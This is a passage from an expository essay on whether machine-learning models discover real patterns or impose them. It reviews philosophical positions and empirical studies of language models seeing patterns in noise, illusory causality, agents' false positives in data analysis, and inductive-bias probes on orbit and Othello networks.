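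Hooker and Hooker acknowledge that people choose the inputs, the outputs and the training data, so the predictions are not entirely naked. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no use of machine learning in science is free of theory, because assumptions enter when researchers formulate the problem, collect the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Researchers who ignore these assumptions can mistake statistical artefacts for structure. Kieval starts from a similar point in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* and argues that an off-the-shelf network may predict accurately without being a scientific representation, a model that justifies inferences about its subject. On this view, scientists who build relevant theory into the architecture gain some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the network tracks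 general structure in the subject.

A network may also seem to have found the essence of a category, the properties that something must have to belong to it. Šekrst and Skansi (2022) argue in *Machine learning and essentialism* that this is not evidence that essences exist in nature. In supervised learning, people supply the labels, so a network trained to separate dogs from cats finds whatever best reproduces a division that people have already made. Failing to find such properties wouldn't show that essences don't exist either, since the method might just be suited to a different kind of problem. Their argument is about essences, though, and a regularity can be real without being one.

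Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, defend a more realist position. They argue that language models can capture the modal structure of language (what is possible, necessary or probable in it) without revealing all its causes or mechanisms. They compare language models to Earth-centred models of the planets, which predicted planetary positions accurately by combining circular motions that need not correspond to anything real. Those models still captured regularities that held for future observations. Ladyman and Nefdt do not think accurate prediction guarantees that a model has captured such structure, but realists treat persistent predictive success as a sign that it has.

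Hooker and Hooker deny that learning algorithms can supply modal information. They disagree with Ladyman and Nefdt partly over what the term covers. Hooker and Hooker mean a theory's account of which states and changes are possible, whereas Ladyman and Nefdt also count any regularity that extends to new cases. A language model that predicts unfamiliar text well has captured some modal structure in this weaker sense. Whether it has captured the stronger kind depends on how it behaves when conditions change.

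Machine-learning researchers may lean away from realism. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers by whether they treat the structure in a network's representations as discovered or as imposed by the network's design and training. Three treated representations as constructions of the model, and none took the realist position that networks discover structures existing in nature. This is thin evidence about the field, since Culcu was the only coder, chose the papers partly because they were accessible to a non-specialist, and included Hooker and Hooker's essay among them.

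### What interventions settle

Realists can reply that the results of experiments don't depend on anyone's purpose. If a technician moves the token from one side of an X-ray to the other, the patient's lungs stay the same, whether the hospital wants a diagnosis or a forecast of demand for beds. Ladyman and Nefdt note that causal modellers take successful intervention as a sign that a model represents causal structure. Dennett also connects patterns with manipulation. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd where people can read it, and changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. He infers that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. But this can't be true of all predictive patterns, because a falling barometer predicts a storm, yet pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

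Interventions also do not determine which correlations a model should use. Suppose people with pneumonia choose hospital A because it has a lung clinic. The illness then affects which token appears in the X-ray, so the correlation is causal, but a model that relied on it would make errors in a city without such a clinic. The correlation between tides and bright nights is useful even though neither causes the other. Experiments do not escape Goodman's riddle either, because every experiment so far has taken place before 2040. Realists and anyone who uses invariance as a test have to assume that the relations they rely on will persist.

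Much of the dispute disappears once the purpose and the population are specified. Suppose the task is to estimate the risk of pneumonia in patients with the shadow, with errors measured by log loss. One model uses the token and gives a risk of 68% at hospital A and 9% at hospital B. The other ignores the token and, after training on equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, gives 49% everywhere. Hospital C has the same pneumonia rate as B, but its technicians place the token as A's do, so the model that uses the token gives 68% there.

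| Hospital | True risk with the shadow | Average loss using the token, in bits | Average loss ignoring it, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| B | 9% | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| C | 9% | 1.55 | 0.97 |

Using the token is better at A and B and worse at C, whatever anyone prefers. Once people choose which row matters and how to measure the loss, the facts about the hospitals determine the numbers. What remains unsettled may simply be a fact that people don't know, such as whether the model will ever be used at a hospital like C.

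General-purpose models are harder to judge because they have no fixed purpose or population. The association between nurses and women helps a language model estimate the gender make-up of a hospital's staff, but it can cause errors about a particular nurse. Although users choose the tasks, knowing when the association stops being informative is knowledge about the world.

Chance correlations are spurious whatever a model is used for. A pattern in a series of fair coin tosses, for example, does not help predict the next toss, so researchers can test whether a model relies on such patterns without first agreeing on its purpose.

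## Do language models find patterns where there are none?

Critics and defenders of emergent structure predict different responses from a language model to random data. If a model treats every correlation as potentially meaningful, it should find rules in noise about as readily as in ordered data. Most explanations of number series in its training text are of series that have a rule, so it has plenty of material for a plausible answer. On Ackermann and Emanuilov's account, it also has no internal signal that the rule is missing.

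Defenders can reply that chance is part of the world a model has to learn. A model predicts text about coin tosses, lotteries and failed drug trials better if it can detect when earlier results don't help predict later ones. After a fair coin lands heads several times, a model that gives heads a 90% chance on the next toss has an average loss of 1.74 bits, while a model that stays at 50% has a loss of 1 bit. On this view, a capable model should often report finding no pattern, and its answers should depend on how strong the evidence is.

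Both predictions concern patterns in data that a user shows a model, not the regularities it learned in training. Three experiments published in 2025 provide evidence on them, though newer models have since replaced all those tested.

### Explaining random numbers

Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the human mind supposes more order in the world than it finds, and he counted this among the "idols of the tribe". In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) tested five language models for the same tendency. They showed each model the first five terms of 724 whole-number series and asked for a one-sentence explanation. Some series were arithmetic, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Others were geometric, had steadily growing differences, or followed one of these rules with a single term off by one. Another 100 increased by random amounts, and the last 100 consisted of random numbers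 from 1 to 99.

A description succeeded if it was consistent with the five numbers. For random series, saying that the series was random also counted as success.

| | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on arithmetic series | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Success on random series | 52% | 43% | 31% | 8% | 0% |
| Answered "random" to random series | 28% | 14% | 17% | 5% | 0% |
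| Success on random series when the prompt allowed "random" | 94% | 97% | 30% | 83% | 86% |

The first three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In many of the failures, a model proposed a rule that a little arithmetic would have disproved. In a pilot test, GPT-4.1 explained 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as alternately adding 31 and subtracting 24. This rule fits the first three numbers, but 9 + 31 is 40, not 25.

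The prompt probably caused many of these errors. It began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series", which implies that there is one. A second version added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. With that addition, Llama 3.3's score on random series rose from 0% to 86%, and it still explained every arithmetic series. It could therefore tell most random series from arithmetic ones, and its first score mostly reflected the prompt's wording. Gemini's score hardly changed, however, and random series that always increased remained difficult. Even with the second prompt, GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 46% of those and Llama on 20%.

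The scoring was generous in some ways. Only 28 of o3's 52 successes under the first prompt were statements that the series was random, and the rest were rules that happened to fit. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, for example, o3 pointed out that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. The rule is correct, but by Dennett's standard it is hardly a pattern. A number from 1 to 99 takes about 6.6 bits to record, so the five together take about 33. The rule's two starting values and two step sizes take about 27 bits, so it is shorter than the list only if its form can be described in less than the remaining 6 or 7.

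Calling a series random also counted as success when the series followed a simple rule with one exception. With the second prompt, o4-mini called 59% of the series with steadily growing differences and one altered term random. A person might well say that it had missed the pattern in those series.

Ishikawa and colleagues used o3 to grade all 3,620 descriptions. They first compared its grades with their own on 21 descriptions, using four categories. The grades matched on 17, and only one of the four disagreements was about whether a description was acceptable. This small check suggests that o3 grades well enough to detect the large differences in the table, but small differences between models may not mean much.

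When o3 graded its 100 descriptions of random series, it rejected 48. Ishikawa and colleagues infer that o3 asserts patterns it can identify as wrong. But the grading prompt named the process behind each series, which revealed that the numbers were random, and o3 did not have this information when it wrote the descriptions. The inference is still plausible, because a proposed rule can be checked against five numbers without knowing where they came from.

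### Rating treatments that make no difference

The illusion of causality is the belief that one thing causes another when the evidence does not support it. Psychologists study it by showing people a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered, and asking how well the medicine works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted this task for three language models. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without treatment. They illustrate the idea with this table:

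| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The usual measure of contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = p(recovery | pill) − p(recovery | no pill) = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0

Forty people took the pill and got better, but 40 in 100 also got better without it, so the table gives no reason to think the pill helped any of them.

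The models rated each treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), and the researchers treated 0 as the correct answer. The median ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, Claude did 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%. The models rated invented medicines at least as highly as real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, so general knowledge about the real drugs can't explain the results.

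The rating scale makes the size of the illusion hard to judge. The prompt labelled 50 "quite effective", so a model that used the midpoint to express uncertainty would appear to endorse the treatment. The scale also had no room below 0 for a harmful treatment, so any uncertainty pushes the average up. Some uncertainty was reasonable. In one scenario that Carro and colleagues list in full, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated ones. With so few untreated patients, the difference between the recovery rates has a margin of error of roughly 44 percentage points. Those records provide no evidence that the medicine works, but they don't show that it is useless either, which could justify a hesitant answer but hardly a rating of 75.

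The models also had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out the table before answering. The experiment included no treatments that worked, so it could not distinguish a model that always answered 50 from one that started too high but raised its rating when a treatment helped, even though the second would be much better at recognising a real effect.

Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same scenarios. People also make mistakes on this kind of task, but they usually see one patient at a time, so their published scores are not a fair comparison. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, included a partial human benchmark. In it, the same three models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town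 and interest in avocado toast. When the prompt cast the model as a journalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied causation in 17.5% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and GPT-4o mini in 35.4%. A separate study had found a rate of 22% in press releases written by people. The comparison is loose because the press releases covered different research, but it doesn't suggest that models are always much more prone to the illusion than people.

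Other researchers have found a similar tendency in models given descriptions of events rather than patient records. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) reports work by Gao and colleagues in which models often treated events as causally related when they were not.

### Noticing a suspicious coincidence

Several rules can fit the same data, so telling a pattern from an accident also requires judging how surprising the data would be under each rule. Suppose a computer program produces 2, 16 and 4, which are all even numbers and all powers of 2. If the program were choosing from all the even numbers up to 100, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three to be powers of 2.

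A standard model of this reasoning assumes that the program picks n examples at random from the numbers that satisfy its rule h. If all the examples fit, their probability is

p(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

where |h| is the number of possibilities the rule allows. Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of 2. After one example, the narrower rule makes the data about 7 times as probable as the broader one does. After three examples, the ratio is (50/7)³, or about 364. This "size principle" explains why people increasingly favour the narrowest rule that fits as they see more examples.

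*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on this number game and compared them with existing data from 606 people. The models saw one to four numbers and had to say whether the program would also produce some other number. The researchers then checked which of 33 rules best matched each model's yes and no answers. They also ran a version with cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston suggest Texas more strongly than they suggest the whole United States.

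Given only the basic question, most models showed little sign of the effect. They tended to accept almost anything. Llama 3 8B accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%. GPT-4o improved slightly when given three or four examples.

The researchers then tried two ways of guiding the models through the possible rules. One prompt gave two worked examples in which the answer named a property that the numbers shared. The other listed the relevant properties of every number, such as 64 being even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With the list, most of the models increasingly preferred narrower rules as they saw more examples, although the effect was uneven among the smaller models. GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's, and it also showed the effect with the worked examples alone.

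GPT-4o identified the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly when asked about them directly, so lack of knowledge does not explain its earlier failure. It apparently compared the rules only when something in the prompt led it to. This gives the defenders some support, since the model could use the evidence correctly. But the list also helped by supplying the same categories that Padmanabhan and colleagues used for scoring, whereas with real data somebody first has to think of the candidate rules.

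A newer study, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments, including the same game, and found a few cases of severe disagreement. In one, the program had produced 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether it would also produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten of their runs, because all the numbers are odd. Only two of eleven people agreed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models commit to the first compact rule that fits, while people also consider whether a number is close to the examples. However, "odd" is the only one of the 33 rules in the earlier study that fits 15, 39 and 35, so an ideal reasoner limited to those rules would also have accepted 41. The case shows that these models generalise differently from people, but it doesn't establish that they see a pattern in noise.

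### Newer models and statistical tools

No one appears to have repeated the number-series or medical experiments on the leading models of 2026. Several studies from that year test related abilities, some with models that could run statistical software.

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the study closest to the medical experiment. It compared nine models with 100 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of community A, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about members of community B, 9 of them favourable. They then chose a teammate from one of the communities. The share of favourable statements was 69% for both, so the researchers took an even split as the unbiased result. People chose B 46% of the time, the models 15% on average, and GPT-5.2, the newest model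 in the study, 12%.

A preference for A may not be an illusion, because the larger sample makes A a very slightly better choice. Someone who starts by treating every rate of good behaviour as equally likely should estimate each community's rate as (favourable + 1)/(total + 2). That gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for A and 10/15, or 66.7%, for B, so a consistent chooser would pick A every time. The task also had no option for "no difference", and Mai and colleagues excluded replies that did not commit to either community.

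One of their control conditions avoids the first problem by changing A's record to 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements, which makes B better by either calculation. GPT-5.2 still chose B only 31% of the time. The difference in quality was small, but this is better evidence that the number of favourable statements swayed the model.

In another task, participants rated how strongly ambiguous events were connected, such as a surge of emails and a promotion decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain", people averaged 4.34 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. GPT-5.2's rating dropped to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 6.98 when the text gave direct evidence for one. The model was responding to evidence, as the defenders predict, but it needed very little evidence to conclude that two events were connected. The medical experiment included only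 treatments that made no difference, so it could not have revealed both tendencies.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested GPT-5.2-Codex, a model that writes and runs its own analyses, on eleven real datasets with a yes-or-no question about each. They also made noise versions by shuffling every column separately, which keeps each column's values but destroys the relationships between columns. The agent scored its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and the researchers ran it 100 times on each version.

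On five datasets, the agent clearly leaned towards yes and gave clearly different answers to the shuffled data. On five others, its average answer was no. The remaining dataset, about schools in California, received a weak yes that overlapped too much with the answers to noise. For every one of the eleven questions, at least one run on the real data supported a yes, so a user who ran the agent once could get a misleading result. The agent also sometimes gave a strong yes to shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues traced this to two errors, misunderstanding statistical significance and trying several tests before relying on the one with the lowest p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.)

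People make the second mistake too, and it can produce false findings even when each test is sound. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measures its effect in eleven language models. Each model analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and had ten rounds to improve its method of analysis. When the models could see the results on the complete data as they searched, 9.6% to 12.5% of their final analyses found a significant effect, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When they had to fix each round's method before seeing that round's data, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%. Applying all the methods from this second condition to the complete data and picking the most significant result raised the rate to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Most of the excess therefore came from searching and selecting on the same data, which would also mislead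 a human analyst.

### Counting both kinds of error

An experiment on noise alone cannot distinguish a model that can tell real patterns from false ones from a model that is just cautious, because always answering "no pattern" would avoid every error. Testing only on real patterns is also insufficient, since a model could find them all by always answering "pattern". Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested some of the strongest models of late 2026 for both errors, reporting false patterns and missing real ones.

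Liu simulated 700 months of investment returns along with eight series that might predict them. In some samples none of the eight predicted returns, and in others one explained a small part of the variation. Four agents could write and run Python code. Each had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat the historical average, or report that it had found no predictability. The table gives the share of samples in which each agent said its model would beat the average. For comparison, the last row gives the results of a conventional statistical test corrected for trying several predictors.

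| | No real predictor | One predictor explaining 1% of the variation | No real predictor, with a 5% rule | One predictor explaining 1%, with a 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | – | – |

The first two columns of results count against the strongest form of the critics' view, at least for the three commercial agents, which reported success far more often when a real predictor existed. They also discounted some coincidences. In 80 of the samples without a real predictor, the best of the eight series passed an uncorrected 5% test about half the time, but the commercial agents reported success in only 16% to 42% of those samples. Qwen3-32B, an older open model, came much closer to what the critics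 predict, reporting success at nearly the same rate whether or not a real predictor existed.

The agents' false-positive rates were still two to five times the conventional test's, largely because the agents required less evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it made as many false positives as each agent, none of the commercial agents was clearly better or worse than the test at detecting real predictors, but Qwen was clearly worse.

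For the last two columns, Liu added a sentence telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, accounting for everything they had tried. False positives almost disappeared, but the agents also detected many fewer of the real predictors. Opus's drop in detections was about what one would expect, since a conventional test with a similar false-positive rate detects about 39% of the real predictors. Sol and Terra became far too cautious, given that a conventional test with a false-positive rate of 1% would have detected about 25%.

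A single sentence about earlier research also had a large effect on how often Sol reported success. In a separate set of samples, Sol did so 19% of the time after reading that this kind of forecasting was very unlikely to work, and 59% after reading that research indicated a real signal. Some difference is reasonable, because earlier findings are evidence, but the optimistic sentence also produced more false positives in samples with no signal.

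Liu's experiment comes close to answering the question for one kind of problem. It covered only simulated returns with at most one linear predictor, and it included no human analysts. Because the agents could run regressions, it also can't separate the language model's contribution from the statistical software's.

A more decisive test would combine Liu's scoring with the shuffled data of Rewolinski and colleagues. Researchers would pair each real dataset with a copy that has the same values in each column but no relationships between the columns. They would also add known patterns of different strengths, because nobody knows for certain which patterns in real data are genuine. Models and people would get the same neutral question, with "no pattern" as an ordinary answer, and the models would try it both with and without statistical tools. If the critics are right, a model without tools will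 report patterns about equally often in both versions of the data. If the defenders are right, a capable model will detect more of the real patterns than guessing would at any given rate of false positives, and its advantage will grow with the strength of the pattern.

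## Do accurate predictors learn the law behind the data?

A model can detect a real pattern without capturing what produces it. Planetary motion is the standard example. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and his rules predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a force between each planet and the Sun:

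F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a single planet orbiting an undisturbed star, both accounts predict the same positions, so a record of those positions is not evidence for one over the other.

A model that has learned the law and one that has only fitted the data differ on new questions. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, ordered by the questions each can help answer. A look-up table holds only memorised answers. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Working out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass increased by 5% takes a simulator that includes the forces. If that increase happened overnight, Newton's law implies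 that Earth would swing in to about 91% of its present distance on each orbit, and the year would shrink to about 332 days. An ellipse fitted to Earth's past positions would still predict the old orbit.

### Testing how a model extrapolates

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed the inductive bias probe, a test for whether a trained network has learned a particular underlying structure. The test is based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which is roughly that no learner extrapolates better than any other when averaged over all possible rules, so every learner must be better suited to some rules than to others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should be good at learning new rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

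The simplest version uses a line of five positions. The network sees sequences of moves (left, right or stay) that start at position 1, and learns to predict the next move. It never sees the positions themselves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state, while "right, right" leads to position 3. The test then has five steps:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to each position at random.
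2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each with the number of its final position.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further, so that it predicts the label from the moves.
4. Record the copy's answers for sequences it has not seen.
5. Repeat this with 100 such datasets, using new random numbers and a fresh copy each time.

Two scores summarise the answers:

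respecting state = how often two sequences in the same state get the same answer

distinguishing state = how often two sequences in different states get different answers

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that gave every input the same answer would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states. The scores compare a network's answers with each other rather than with an answer key, because there can be several correct ways to extrapolate from a small dataset.

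Planets have continuous states, so for orbits the researchers measure how similar the network's answers are for pairs of inputs. They compare this similarity with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state.

The inductive bias probe tests which structure a network relies on when it learns something new, which is close to what ontological commitment means for a learner. Researchers more often use a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activity matches some quantity, but this can detect information the network never uses.

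### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million weights and was given only the coordinates of each star and its planets. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet doesn't move.

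The probe nevertheless found little inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

The researchers also tested whether it could learn to predict forces. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For five samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies, the search returned these formulas:

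| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five equations don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

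Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each sample was 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, so a network that applied one wrong law should have produced roughly the same formula each time. The differing formulas are better evidence that its predictions followed no simple law.

The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could not infer it from the coordinates. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The solar-system experiment avoids the problem because the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. The network still did badly, so the missing masses cannot explain the whole failure.

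### Legal moves without the whole board

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the line of positions and on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The Othello networks learned from 20 million games, each recorded as a list of squares. The most likely next move according to the networks was legal in more than 99% of cases in Othello and 100% on the line. The probe's results were much weaker:

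| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without prior training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training the transformer to predict Othello moves made it no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

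One reason is that the networks partly grouped boards by their legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. The gap appeared in all five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested, and also on the line. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line allow the same three moves, so a network can predict the next move without telling them apart. It still has to track when the position will reach an end, but a transformer can do this by recounting the moves from the start of the sequence. An LSTM or Mamba-2 has to update a running memory instead, which may be why both did better on the line.

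The Othello networks did learn something useful about the board from predicting moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to identify which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on similar tasks. The probe therefore measures how well a network's extrapolations fit a particular structure, and a low score does not mean the network learned nothing about that structure.

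### Three changes to the orbit network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network failed and traced the problem to three design choices.

The original network received each coordinate as a token rather than a number. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins. Each bin had its own randomly initialised embedding, so neighbouring bins were initially as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained embeddings that matched the true coordinate and found one with an R² of only about 0.86 on each axis. A circular orbit plotted along these directions came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to compute from such distorted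 coordinates.

In smaller experiments on simple waves, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins made the error in the map about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data cut it by a little more than half. Fewer bins therefore give a better map, but they also make the predicted positions coarser.

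The poor map can't be the full explanation, because the original network predicted positions very accurately and so must have recovered fine distinctions between bins somewhere. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored the map in a nonlinear form that their method would miss.

Using the coordinates directly as numbers removes the need to learn a map, but it makes long forecasts less stable. To forecast many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up. In these experiments, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by training the network to predict the correct next position from past positions with random noise added, which taught it to recover from its own errors. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates beat those that used bins at every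 data size tested. Without noise, they could do worse than those that used bins when there was plenty of data. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues, who had also tried continuous coordinates, found that bins worked better.

Even after both changes, the network did not represent forces well. It had learned to fit ellipses. The third change was to shorten the attention window, which is the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law makes two positions enough, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

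r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where a(t) is the planet's acceleration, the force divided by its mass. The first two terms just continue the planet's motion in a straight line. To predict how the path bends, a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration or something equivalent. With a hundred positions, it can fit a curve to the past and extend it.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to measure how well each network's internal activity matched the force and the shape of the ellipse:

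| Attention window | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. Longer windows also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points.

These measurements don't directly overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe, so they did not test whether their network would use forces to learn a new task. They also gave every star the same mass, so a planet's current position determines its acceleration, and two successive positions determine its whole orbit. Both networks therefore had enough information to calculate both quantities, and the table measures only how directly each quantity appears in their internal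 activity.

### What the orbit results mean for each view

For one planet and one star, an elliptical orbit follows exactly from Newton's law, and predictions based on the ellipse stay correct until something disturbs the planet. The ellipse is therefore real structure, unlike the coincidental lake behind a duck in a photo. The orbit experiments test how much of the real structure a network learns, not whether it can tell real structure from coincidence.

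Critics can point out that the training objective never favoured forces. Researchers who chose the window with the lowest forecasting error would have picked the long one, which produced the network that fitted ellipses. But the two-position network was trained only on positions, without a formula or any examples of forces, and forces still appeared in its internal activity. This is evidence that prediction can lead a network to an underlying mechanism.

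But the window is also an added assumption of the kind that identifiability theorems require. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Two positions would not have been enough for the original data, in which the stars had different masses. A planet's path through the same two points would bend more sharply around a heavier star, so a network would need at least a third position to infer the star's mass. A scientist who didn't know the law would not know which window to choose. This favours the view that structure emerges only with suitable assumptions, although the assumption here was much weaker than building in the law itself.

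Whether the ellipse-fitting network counts as a failure also depends on its purpose. It is the better model for someone who only wants to forecast undisturbed orbits, and it fails only if the task includes questions that take more than an ellipse to answer.

### Do the results carry over to large language models?

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked for the strength at the rest. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention forces. Most predictions were poor.

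Newton's law would have given the models every missing value in the example prompt. At coordinates (−26.06, −7.01), the outcome is 0.00002908, and multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. The same calculation at another labelled point also gives about 0.0212, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at each remaining point gives the missing value. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so they apparently did not recognise that it applied. All three models are now out of date, and five systems are too few for a firm conclusion.

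Large models may also differ from the orbit network because it had a single task, while a language model has to predict many kinds of text. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied the effect of varied tasks by training small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only the answers and code numbers for the cities. Those trained on two or three tasks developed more similar internal maps than those trained on one, even when they had no tasks in common. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of internal activity resembled a world map.

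Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The seven-task network could not use these cities in other tasks when it learned about them mainly from distances, but it often could when it learned about them from angles. So a network with a map that serves many tasks may still fail to add new facts to that map.

Language models can also learn a structure without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models a list of the words visited on a random walk across it. The models' internal states came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and asked the models to apply it to another word. Open models got only about 40% right on the smallest grid, although some exceeded 75% when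 the prompt stated every word's coordinates. The leading reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

In the follow-up paper *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) first gave models solved examples from other grids with different words. This improved the accuracy of nine models. In the models they examined internally, the layout was about as easy to read with the examples as without them, but erasing it hurt performance more with the examples, which suggests that they had mainly increased how much the models used the layout. A model can therefore fail a test like that of Vafa and colleagues even though it has encoded the relevant structure.

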